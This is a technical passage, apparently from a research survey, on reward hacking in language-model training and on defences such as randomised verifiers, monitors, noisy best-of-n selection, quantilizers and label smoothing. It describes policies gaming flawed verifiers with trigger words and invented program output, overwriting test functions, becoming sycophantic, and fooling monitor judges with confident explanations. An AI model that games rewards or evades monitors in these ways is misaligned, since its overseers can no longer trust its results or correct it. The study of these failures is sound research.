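Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors mostly delay learning. This fits the results for Qwen, which lost at most 3.4 points. OLMo lost 4 to 6 points in three of the random settings and 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of the model's correct answers. The learning rate fell over the 500 steps, so a run that started slowly had little chance to catch up.

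When the trigger word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and then did the sum in the usual way. Soon nearly every response earned full reward, right or wrong, so training could no longer improve the arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off. When the trigger word was "python", the policy learned to write a short program and make up the program's output, and accuracy collapsed. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, while the true answer is 79.637. Both results also appeared with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

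To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get if a perfect verifier scored them. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. They then trained OLMo about 60 more times, using a different three-word phrase as the trigger each time. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly died out.

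Two of these phrases show how much the starting frequency can matter. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 per cent of the untrained model's responses and "let me verify" in 5.9 per cent, and their conditional advantages were almost equal (−0.13 and −0.14). Rewarding "reason step by" reduced accuracy to 2 per cent, as the policy began repeating the prompt instead of answering. With "let me verify", accuracy was 89 per cent, close to clean training, even though the verifier accepted every response that contained the phrase.

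### When the trigger pays part of the time

In another experiment, the verifier accepted responses with a trigger only some of the time. When the trigger "python" worked 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy at first fell as if it were collapsing, then began to recover after about 100 steps and ended below the clean level. When "python" worked 50 per cent of the time, neither model learned the exploit, and training was only slightly slower than with a correct verifier.

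This differs from the random flips in earlier experiments because only the exploit's payoff falls. The average rewards for three kinds of response are:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer with "python" | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger always works | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trigger works half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trigger always works, 25% of all marks flipped | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The exploit falls behind a correct answer only when the trigger itself is unreliable.

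But at the start of training, an honest attempt succeeds only about 20 per cent of the time, so its average reward is about 0.2, while a trigger that works half the time averages at least 0.5. The exploit is still ahead after GRPO's normalization, with an expected advantage of about +0.50 in a group with one exploit and three honest attempts. If these initial rewards determined the outcome, the policy would have learned the exploit.

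The comparison changes as the policy gets better at arithmetic. Once honest attempts succeed 85 per cent of the time, the expected advantage of the same exploit is about −0.59. An exploit with payoff $q$ therefore has only a limited time to spread, until honest accuracy passes $q$. In a simple model, the logarithm of the exploit's odds grows at a rate proportional to its lead over honest work. If honest accuracy rises steadily from $p_0$ at speed $v$, the total growth before the lead disappears is

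$$\eta\,\frac{(q-p_0)^2}{2v}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $p_0 = 0.2$, this is four times as large for a payoff of 0.8 as for a payoff of 0.5. Suppose the odds grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, at the lower payoff. They would then grow by a factor of $e^4$, about 55, at the higher one. An exploit that starts in 1 per cent of responses would peak at 2.7 per cent in the first case and at about 36 per cent in the second, before honest work overtook it. If it always paid, honest work would never overtake it.

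This matches the order of the three results, including Qwen's fall and partial recovery at 80 per cent. It also shows why the exploit has to start out rare. If it started in 20 per cent of responses, the same growth at a payoff of 0.5 would take it to about 40 per cent. The real damage could be worse, because the calculation has honest accuracy rising on schedule even while the exploit takes over the training data. At the other extreme, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw in the verifier had no effect on it.

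Gupta and Joshi instead write that when the flawed verifier accepted the trigger only half the time, the policy did not learn it because the trigger's conditional advantage was too low. That cannot be the reason, because conditional advantage is calculated from the perfect verifier's marks. For the same starting policy, it is the same whether the flawed verifier accepts "python" always, 80 per cent of the time or 50 per cent of the time.

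"Certainly" is a different case because adding the word doesn't make a response less likely to be correct, and it gives a wrong response a chance of passing. Including it therefore raises the expected reward at any acceptance rate. A lower rate still reduces the harm. Once every response contains a trigger that works half the time, the verifier behaves just like one that accepts half of all wrong answers at random. Correct answers still receive more reward on average, so the policy can keep learning arithmetic. Training with "Certainly" did improve as Egashira and colleagues lowered the acceptance rate.

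A model can also learn an exploit that earns only half the full reward if it already uses the exploit often when training starts. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis that is right half the time. Agreeing with the doctor's reference answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with a mistaken patient earned 0.5. The model became more sycophantic, even though it could have earned more by always being right. Always agreeing with the patient earns 0.75 on average, so honest answers have to be correct at least 75 per cent of the time to earn as much. The untrained model also agreed with mistaken patients fairly often, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce.

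Some exploits earn reward every time, but only on a few tasks. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small Qwen coding model on 250 Python tasks whose original tests, about three per task, let some wrong programs through. A second set of runs used about a hundred extra tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks than models trained with the extra tests. The share of wrong programs earning reward also did not grow during training. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task rarely helps with another, so there may have been no general exploit to learn. The runs were short and used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find one.

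### Rotating verifiers and trusted checks

A designer who doesn't know the exploit cannot make the verifier reject it half the time, but could keep several verifiers and pick one at random each time an answer is scored. If all of them accept correct answers and an exploit fools only one in four, correct answers still earn 1 and the exploit earns 0.25 on average. The designer doesn't need to know which verifier has the flaw. Averaging all four verdicts gives the same expected reward with less noise, so the main advantage of picking one at random is running one verifier per scoring instead of four.

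Rotation fails when one exploit fools most of the verifiers. Wong and colleagues trained policies against a monitor, a language model that looks for reward hacking, and then showed the resulting responses to three other models. The monitor's accuracy had fallen by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of the other three, which were not used in training, fell by 30 to 34 per cent. An exploit that fools three of four verifiers in a rotation would still receive an average reward of 0.75. Wong and colleagues note that stronger or better-prompted judges might share fewer weaknesses.

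Occasional use of a trusted verifier also lowers an exploit's average payoff. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed verifier with the perfect one. When the perfect verifier marked one step in ten, "python" was worth 0.9 on average, and training still collapsed, only slightly more slowly. When it marked every other step, "python" was worth 0.5, and training did not collapse. This agrees with the experiment on acceptance rates. For triggers that led to a plateau, one trusted step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay.

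In most of these runs the policy still learned the trigger, but combined it with correct work, which satisfied both verifiers. From then on the flawed verifier accepted everything, and the policy learned arithmetic only from the trusted steps. This is a good result if the trigger is a harmless word, but the policy keeps a habit that could do harm if the trusted checks later stopped.

Checking half of all steps takes a lot of work, but in ordinary deterrence a larger penalty can make up for rarer checks. Suppose the trainer checks 10 per cent of exploit responses and gives each one it catches a reward of $-L$. The exploit then earns $0.9 - 0.1L$ on average, which is less than the 0.2 an honest response earns if $L$ is above 7.

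GRPO's normalization undermines this calculation. In a group of four, a single heavily penalized response gets an advantage of about −1.73 however large the penalty is, because the penalty also inflates the standard deviation. If an exploit escapes the check and the other three responses are honest attempts with 20 per cent accuracy, the exploit gets an average advantage of about +1.33. No penalty can then make the exploit's expected advantage negative unless the trainer checks more than about 43 per cent of such responses. The required share falls to about 13 per cent if honest accuracy is 85 per cent. A trainer who relies on rare checks with large penalties should therefore not divide by the standard deviation.

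### Hack detectors that make mistakes

Monitors lower an exploit's payoff without needing a trusted verifier, but they also punish some honest work. Wong and colleagues mainly studied them on programming problems. The prompt includes the name of the function that tests the code, and a loophole lets the policy replace that function with its own. Passing the tests earns 3 points, and code that runs earns another 0.5. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier report on the same benchmark, found that Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack 0.09 per cent of the time before training, and hacked 79 per cent of the time after training without a monitor.

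Let $R$ be the reward for passing, $L$ the penalty for a flagged response, $m$ the share of hacks the monitor catches, $f$ the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags and $s$ the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem. Leaving out the 0.5 points that both usually earn, a hack earns $R - mL$ on average and an honest attempt earns $sR - fL$. Honest work pays better when

$$s > 1 - (m-f)\,\frac{L}{R}$$

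The difference $m - f$ is again Youden's index, now for the monitor. If the monitor is 90 per cent accurate on both kinds of response and the penalty equals the reward, a hack earns 0.8 points in total. Honest attempts earn about 1.25 points at a 35 per cent success rate, which is where Wong and colleagues report that hacking usually starts.

That average obscures the results on hard problems. With this monitor, honest work earns more reward than hacking only on problems that the policy solves more than 20 per cent of the time. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so it can reinforce hacking on harder problems even when honest work earns more overall. *Steering RL Training* describes a failure of this kind, in which hacks earned more on average than ordinary wrong answers despite frequent penalties.

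Under the formula, easier problems should also help, because they raise $s$. Wong and colleagues found that they did, even without a monitor. All ten runs on their hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60 per cent of runs on the easiest set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later.

The payoff comparison predicts results less well for weaker monitors. At 70 per cent accuracy, honest work should earn more reward only on problems with a success rate above 60 per cent, so hacking should usually spread. In the earlier report, however, the only penalty run in which hacking rose above 20 per cent used a 90 per cent accurate monitor. That report used three runs of 200 training steps per setting. Hacks were so rare at the start that some of the other runs may have ended before hacking could spread.

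A trainer can also use a monitor for *screening*, which drops flagged responses from the update instead of penalizing them. With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate was 0.9 per cent under screening and almost zero under penalties. With imperfect monitors, it rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening probably does worse because a dropped hack has no effect on the policy, while a missed hack still earns its full reward. The average update therefore favours hacking, even if the monitor rarely misses a hack. Heavy screening also leaves fewer responses in each batch, so each missed hack has more influence on the update.

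Screening does less damage than a penalty when the monitor flags an honest solution by mistake. The penalty trains the policy to avoid whatever that solution did well, whereas screening only discards it. At equal monitor accuracy, policies trained with screening had a solve rate 2.3 percentage points higher than those trained with a penalty.

Wong and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare random errors with systematic ones. They simulated monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random. Simulated monitors with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved the policy's ability to solve problems as well as or better than real monitors with similar or higher initial accuracy. Unlike the random errors, the real monitors' errors had patterns that the policy could exploit. Under a language-model judge, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from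 5 to 29 per cent, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5 to 21 per cent. The judge was slightly less accurate on hacks with these features.

This result doesn't justify adding random errors to a real monitor, because the noise would not remove the patterns that the policy exploits. If the judge misses every hack that comes with a confident explanation, flipping 10 per cent of its verdicts catches one such hack in ten and penalizes one honest solution in ten. The difference $m-f$ for those hacks is zero both before and after the flips, so the flips don't make the exploit less attractive relative to honest work.

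Small or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking in these experiments, and very strong ones caused a different failure. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to a monitor's score, 40 per cent of runs produced policies that gave only wrong answers. In the medical task, a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems together brought sycophancy down to the level seen in training without the loophole, with no loss of accuracy.

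### Randomness as a defense against human gaming

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the examiners would test. Economists and computer scientists have since worked out when such unpredictability discourages gaming, but their conditions only partly apply to a trained policy.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study people who can, at a cost, change how they look to a classifier without becoming better qualified. In one example, half the applicants are qualified and have a score of 2, and the rest have a score of 1. Admission is worth 1, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the classifier admits only applicants with a 2, every unqualified applicant raises their score, and accuracy is 50 per cent. If it also admits applicants with a 1 half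 the time, raising a score improves the chance of admission by only 0.5, so the expected gain is no more than the cost. Nobody games the classifier, and accuracy rises to 75 per cent.

Braverman and Garg prove a general version for a single score and a broad class of costs. If the aim is to maximize accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming, at least one optimal classifier gives nobody a reason to game. But the designer has to commit to the randomness, because once everyone shows their true score, the designer could do better by admitting only the qualified, and applicants who expect this will start gaming again. Noise in the scores can have the same effect without this commitment.

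Commitment is easy in reinforcement learning, because the reward code draws its random numbers whatever the policy does. The condition that gaming must have a downside is harder to meet, because a policy that writes "python" loses only the correct answers it gives up and incurs any KL penalty. The example also relies on rewarding unqualified people who don't cheat. A verifier that did the same would accept half of all ordinary wrong answers, which would halve the reward for learning to be correct. However, the applicants know the rule and respond to it at once, whereas a policy first has to produce the exploit by chance. The exploit's rarity can therefore protect a trainer, an effect the theory does not cover.

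Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a worker with two tasks. The employer wants balanced effort, but one task is easier for the worker, and only the worker knows which. Under any transparent linear pay scheme in their model, at least one type of worker neglects the harder task. The employer can instead toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task pays more. A worker who dislikes risk will then put effort into both tasks, to avoid having neglected the one that pays more.

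Transparent pay is still better if the worker has no private information or isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. Ederer and colleagues also point out that the coin toss gives even a risk-averse worker no reason to balance effort when each task can only succeed or fail and effort raises the chance of success.

Standard policy-gradient training maximizes average reward and is not risk-averse, so tossing a coin between two reward functions has the same optimum as averaging them. If one function gives task A a weight of 1 and task B a weight of 0.2, and the other reverses the weights, each task has an average weight of 0.6, and the policy can still neglect whichever is harder. Pass-or-fail verifiers also resemble the case in which the coin toss fails even for a risk-averse worker. A trainer could make the policy cautious by scoring each response with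 both functions and counting only the lower score, but that needs no randomness.

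## What does noise do when a reward model picks among samples?

When a reward model picks the best of several responses, noise in its scores changes which responses win on average, and one kind of noise has nearly the same effect as a KL penalty. If the highest-scoring responses are the best on average, noise only wastes samples. If they are worse on average than responses that score slightly lower, noise can recover much of the lost quality, though drawing fewer samples often works as well. Most of these findings do not apply to reinforcement learning.

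### Gumbel noise and soft selection

Suppose we add a random number $B g_i$ to each score $r_i$ before best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. Here $B$ sets the scale of the noise and each $g_i$ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.28 and $P(g \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$. Response $i$ then wins with probability

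$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_i/B}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j/B}}$$

This is the Gumbel-max trick, which *Local Perturb-and-MAP for Structured Prediction* (2016) credits to work by Yellott and McFadden in the 1970s. It works because of a property of exponential waiting times. If each response has an independent, exponentially distributed waiting time with rate $e^{r_i/B}$, the chance that a particular response has the shortest time is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Minus the logarithm of each waiting time is $r_i/B$ plus standard Gumbel noise, so the response with the shortest time has the highest noisy score.

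With two responses, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model with the score difference divided by $B$. At $B = 1$, the noisy reward model therefore chooses between them as inconsistently as the annotators whose choices it was trained to predict.

According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), normal noise has no such closed formula. With two responses, though, it behaves almost the same as Gumbel noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a response that leads by one point wins 92 per cent of the time under normal noise and 93 per cent under Gumbel noise. The difference is greater when $n$ is large, because the tails of a normal distribution shrink faster. A fixed amount of normal noise therefore gradually loses its effect as $n$ grows, while Gumbel noise does not.

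*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) proposed sampling with these weights directly. A very small $B$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives a random pick, which is the same as using the original policy. For values in between, as $n$ grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/B}/Z(x)$, with $B$ as the penalty coefficient. Adding Gumbel noise before selection therefore has nearly the same effect as a KL penalty when $n$ is large.

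For scores between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues proved that the remaining KL distance from this optimum is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac{1}{2B}\Big)$$

At $B = 0.5$, the bound falls below 0.09 nats with 16 samples. At $B = 0.1$, reaching 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 samples, because the optimum under a light penalty concentrates on responses that a small sample rarely contains. In a toy example with three possible responses, ordinary best-of-n needed about 50 samples to come close to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL distance, while soft selection could get close with far fewer.

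### When the top scores are right on average

Getting more proxy reward for a given KL distance is useful only if the proxy deserves it, and adding noise can easily make things worse. Let each response have a true value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let its score be that value plus an independent normal error, also with variance 1. The highest of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77 on average. If we add normal noise with variance $v$ to the scores, the expected true value of the winner is

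$$\frac{1.77}{\sqrt{2+v}}$$

The expected true reward of the chosen sample is about 1.25 without noise and about 1.02 with noise of variance 1. Best-of-n without noise would reach 1.02 with only eight or nine samples, so the noise wastes nearly half of the 16. Getting back to 1.25 with the noise would take about 40 samples.

No amount of noise helps in this example, because with independent normal errors a higher score always means a higher expected true value.

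### When the top scores are wrong

Now suppose we draw 100 responses, of which 89 are ordinary, 10 are good and one is an exploit. Ordinary responses score 0, good ones score 1, and the exploit scores higher than that although it is worthless. Without noise, the exploit always wins. With Gumbel noise, the chance of picking a good response depends on how far the exploit is ahead:

| Noise scale $B$ | Exploit scores 1.2 | Exploit scores 3 |
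|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 21% |
| 2.0 | 15% | 15% |

A random pick would be good 10 per cent of the time. Noise works well when the exploit's lead is small, because the ten good responses together have more chances to win than the single exploit. When the lead is larger, any noise strong enough to hide it also hides most of the difference between good and ordinary responses. Noise therefore helps most when exploits are rarer than good responses and the reward model overrates them only slightly.

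*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) draws the same contrast. It shows theoretically that hard selection is better when rewards are light-tailed, as in the normal example, because extreme scores then usually come from unusually good responses. When rewards are heavy-tailed, softer selection is safer because the most extreme scores are more likely to be errors. The paper's method adjusts how hard it selects based on the shape of the tail, and it did better than fixed rules on maths, multiple-choice and human-preference tests.

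A designer who suspects that the top scores are wrong can also lower them selectively. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a method that trains an extra model to make predictions about typical responses, then reduces the score of any response on which those predictions are poor. The method substantially reduced reward hacking in best-of-n. Unlike noise, this penalty lowers the score of the exploit itself, but only if the exploit looks unusual, so it would do little about a common habit such as padding.

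### Finding where true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues measured best-of-n curves that rise and then fall. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to explain this shape and find the peak. They rank responses by proxy score and treat true reward as a function of the percentile $u$, which runs from 0 to 1. In one toy example, true reward is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so it peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top.

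In best-of-n sampling, the selected sample's percentile $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. With the peak of the true reward set to 1, the expected true reward is 0.19 for a single sample, reaches 0.68 at 12 or 13 samples, and falls to 0.32 at 80 and 0.03 at 1,000. Adding Gumbel noise with $B = 0.08$ to the percentiles would keep it at about 0.66 even with 1,000 samples. The noise prevents nearly all of the decline but does no better than stopping at 12 samples without noise.

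Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem about methods in which increasing one parameter, such as $n$, makes higher-scoring responses more likely. They conclude that expected true reward can have at most one peak or trough as the parameter increases. If true reward rises with the proxy among low-scoring responses but falls among the top ones, strong enough selection inevitably leads to reward hacking.

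The theorem also requires that true reward change direction at most once as the percentile rises. Suppose true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99th, and 0 elsewhere. The expected true reward of best-of-n rises from 0.41 with one sample to 0.63 with three, drops to 0.29 with 25, and climbs to 0.99 with 500. A search over n that stops at the first peak would miss the higher reward at larger n.

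Their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. It works as follows:

1. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles.
2. It estimates how expected true reward changes as selection gets stronger.
3. It solves for the parameter value at which that change is zero.

For soft best-of-n, the condition in the last step means that selection pressure should increase while proxy and true reward have positive covariance among the responses likely to win, and stop increasing when that covariance reaches zero. However, the theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, and Khalaf and colleagues found the calculation numerically unstable for this method.

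They also introduced *best-of-Poisson*, which randomizes the number of samples and leaves the scores alone. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, generates that many responses and keeps the highest-scoring. The winner's percentile then has density

$$(1+\mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

The exponential gives best-of-Poisson almost the same shape as the KL-penalized optimum. At equal proxy reward, its KL distance from the original policy exceeds the optimum's by at most 0.007 nats. Its practical advantage is that its single parameter, $\mu$, can be adjusted continuously, whereas $n$ must be a whole number. Because best-of-Poisson follows the optimum for the proxy so closely, it overoptimizes in the same way if $\mu$ is too high.

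One controlled experiment used 60,000 generated summaries of a single Reddit post, with a reward model's scores as the true reward. The proxy matched those scores except at the top, where it reversed the order. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature got about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. But this compares the two methods at the same $n$, and ordinary best-of-n could have used fewer samples.

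A second experiment used reward models whose errors arose in training. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, labelled by a separate reward model that served as the gold standard. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In runs where gold reward rose and then fell, tuned soft selection reached the same peak as the other two methods and then stayed almost level as $n$ grew. In some runs gold reward fell from the start, so a random response was best. In others it dipped or stayed flat before rising.

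Hacking was more pronounced when the proxy was trained with a quarter of the preference labels reversed. Unlike selection noise, wrong labels can leave a reward model with lasting errors.

Tuned selection also reduced hacking in later tests on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, another set of difficult questions with known answers, even for reward models with 8 billion parameters. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends the approach to several language models and reward models at once, using a small set of trusted scores to set the weight of each. Its tuned combination kept improving as the number of samples grew and outperformed best-of-n.

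These methods all need trusted scores to choose the right strength of selection. Without them, a designer would have to guess how much noise to add, and the normal example shows that the right amount may be none. The designer could use the same scores to tune $n$ just as well. The main advantage of tuned noise is that drawing too many samples afterwards does little harm.

### Picking at random from the top

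A *quantilizer* uses randomness differently. It ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. The base distribution might represent what a human would plausibly do. For a language model, it could be the policy's responses before any optimization. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea.

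Quantilizers are attractive because they guarantee a limit on expected harm, even of kinds that nobody thought to include in the utility function. Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ raises the probability of any action by a factor of at most $1/q$, so the expected value of any non-negative measure of harm is at most $1/q$ times its value under the base distribution. If the base policy produces a disastrous response once in a million tries, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent does so at most once in 100,000, and one that picks from the top 1 per cent does so at most once in 10,000.

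Best-of-n has a similar guarantee without added randomness. It can only choose a response it has drawn, so it raises a response's probability by a factor of at most $n$. Best-of-10 thus has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$, but its average proxy percentile is 91, compared with 95 for the quantilizer. This fits Taylor's proof that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same cost bound.

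A quantilizer also ignores how far ahead the top responses are. In the example with 100 responses, picking at random from the ten highest-scoring gives a good response 90 per cent of the time, whether the exploit scores 1.2 or 3. With Gumbel noise, the best rates were 75 per cent when the exploit scored 1.2 and 21 per cent when it scored 3. Much of the benefit comes from using ranks instead of raw scores. Khalaf and colleagues apply soft selection to percentiles, which likewise limits the effect of a single huge error. The rule still fails if exploits are common, and if they made up the whole top 10 per cent, every pick would be an exploit.

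MIRI also notes that the result depends heavily on the base distribution, that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and that the bound on expected harm weakens with each separate choice because the factors multiply. An agent that picks from the top 10 per cent at each of five steps can make a harmful sequence up to 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the guarantee is useful for choosing a whole response but not for choosing each word.

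### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Noise changes the average result of selection because taking a maximum is not linear, so a random bonus can make a lower-scoring sample win. With Gumbel noise of scale 0.2, best-of-100 picks a good response with a score of 1 over the exploit with a score of 1.2 most of the time. A policy gradient is linear in the scores, so independent noise averages out, apart from the effects of group normalization. During training, the same noisy scores still average 1.2 for the exploit and 1 for a good response, plus the same constant for both, so without a KL penalty nothing in the average update favours the good response.

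In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty therefore plays the role that Gumbel noise plays in selection. Randomly flipping marks can also play this role, because it acts like a heavier KL penalty.

Some training methods do take a maximum. They draw several responses to each prompt, keep the highest-scoring one, train the policy to imitate it and repeat. Noise added before the selection then matters, but its effect fades over the rounds. With many samples and perfect imitation, each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/B}$, so $k$ rounds multiply it by

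$$e^{kr/B}$$

which is the same as one round with noise of scale $B/k$. In the example, good responses start out ten times as common as the exploit. With $B = 0.2$, the exploit gains on them by a factor of $e$ in each round, overtakes them in the third, and outnumbers them by about 2,200 to 1 after ten. To prevent this, the trainer would have to restart from the original policy in each round or penalize distance from it.

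Best-of-16 sampling can make a response at most 16 times more likely, so an exploit that appears once in a million responses would appear at most 16 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced and can make the exploit more likely again.

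## Do smoothed or noisy preference labels make reward models harder to exploit?

Smoothing preference labels limits how much a reward model can learn from any one comparison, which protects it from some random labeling mistakes. Smoothing does not limit the scores of responses unlike those the annotators compared, and a strongly optimized policy tends to produce such responses. Wrong labels have made overoptimization worse in several experiments. Methods that soften only the labels that look unreliable are more promising. Hardly anyone has measured how ordinary smoothing affects true reward during reinforcement learning.

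### A cap on the score gap

Let $\Delta = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$ be the score gap between the chosen and the rejected response. The ordinary loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, keeps falling as the gap grows. Label smoothing at rate $\varepsilon$ treats the annotator's choice as wrong with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

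The derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero at

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is about 2.2, and the model then gives the chosen response a 90 per cent chance of winning. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the rate in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the cap is about 2.9. (The smoothing formula for classifiers spreads $\alpha$ over all classes, so with two classes $\varepsilon = \alpha/2$.)

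The cap is the gap for a pair on which annotators always agree. If they instead prefer one response a fraction $p$ of the time, smoothing changes the target from $p$ to $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gap shrinks by 31 per cent for $p = 0.9$, from 2.20 to 1.52, and by 20 per cent for $p = 0.6$, from 0.41 to 0.32.

Much of this effect arises because smoothing uniformly shrinks the reward, which acts like a heavier KL penalty. GRPO's normalization cancels this shrinking. Smoothing can change how much an exploit is rewarded relative to a real improvement only because it shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones.

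### Smoothed labels and flipped labels

As in classification, randomly flipping preference labels with probability $\varepsilon$ gives the same expected loss as smoothing them if the trainer redraws the flips each time the model sees a pair.

Flipping labels once, before training, has the same expected effect during the first pass, but the model can memorize the flips if it trains on the same pairs again. If a mislabeled pair occurs only once in the data, the hard-label loss on that pair keeps falling as the reward gap grows without limit in the wrong direction.

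Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show in *Iterative Data Smoothing* how much damage one wrong label can do. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that single comparison has a 27 per cent chance of favouring the third response. If it does, a reward model that fully minimizes the hard-label loss scores the third response infinitely far above the first, and the policy moves to the third response.

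With smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the third response would score only 2.2 points above the first. It would still rank highest, but the KL penalty would again limit how strongly the policy favours it. If the responses started with equal probabilities, the optimal policy would choose it 86 per cent of the time with a KL coefficient of 1, and 46 per cent of the time with a coefficient of 5. With hard labels, the optimal policy chooses it 100 per cent of the time at any coefficient.

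Stopping early protects the model better in this example. Zhu and colleagues prove that a single gradient step on the whole data set, starting from equal scores, gives each response a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. The first response would have about 461 more wins than losses, and the third would have 1 more. This helps explain why a single pass over preference data works well in practice. However, the ranking depends partly on how often annotators saw each response, so one with 600 wins and 400 losses would outrank one with 100 wins and no losses.

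### Moving labels toward the model's own predictions

Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, changes the labels during training. Each label $y$ starts at 1 if the first response in the pair won and at 0 if it lost. After each pass, the trainer moves it toward the model's current prediction:

$$y \leftarrow (1-b)\,y + b\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the first response's score minus the second's, and $b$ sets how fast the labels move toward the model's predictions. The language-model experiments used $b = 0.7$. At that value, a label of 1 drops to 0.51 after one pass if the model gives the first response a 30 per cent chance of winning, but only to 0.93 if the model gives it a 90 per cent chance.

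The method relies on frequent comparisons changing the scores quickly, before their labels have moved much. A rare comparison changes the scores so slowly that its label approaches one half while the gap between the two scores is still near zero, and further training on it then has little effect. In the example with three responses, the third would stay close to its starting score whichever way its one comparison went, while the first would rise above it.

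Training has to stop in time, though. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any pair with mixed results, the scores and labels stop changing only when the score gap is zero and the label is one half, so even well-supported preferences would eventually fade. Their guarantee covers a period in which the scores have converged but the labels have barely moved. A $b$ of 0.7 falls outside that period, because one pass replaces most of each label. In practice, at the end of each pass, they restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

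Zhu and colleagues tested iterative smoothing with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They sampled preference labels for pairs of responses from its Bradley-Terry probabilities, then trained proxy reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. With hard labels, the proxies began to overfit after one or two passes over the data. The researchers then used PPO to optimize a small policy against the best checkpoint from each training method. Gold reward started to fall within a few thousand steps under hard labels but kept rising under iterative smoothing.

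This is some of the most direct evidence that softer labels can hold back overoptimization. But the label noise in the experiment was random by design, which favoured the method. Human annotators can also share a bias, and a reward model that has learned that bias will move the labels toward it. Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to variance in the preference data but acknowledge that bias may contribute. The experiment compared the method with hard labels, so it does not show whether constant smoothing would have done as well.

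### Responses unlike the training data

The cap limits the reward gap only between responses that annotators compared. Suppose every training pair differs by 100 words and the longer response always wins. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a reward model that scores by length learns to add 2.2 points per 100 words. Every training pair stays within the cap, but a policy that adds 1,000 words gains 22 points.

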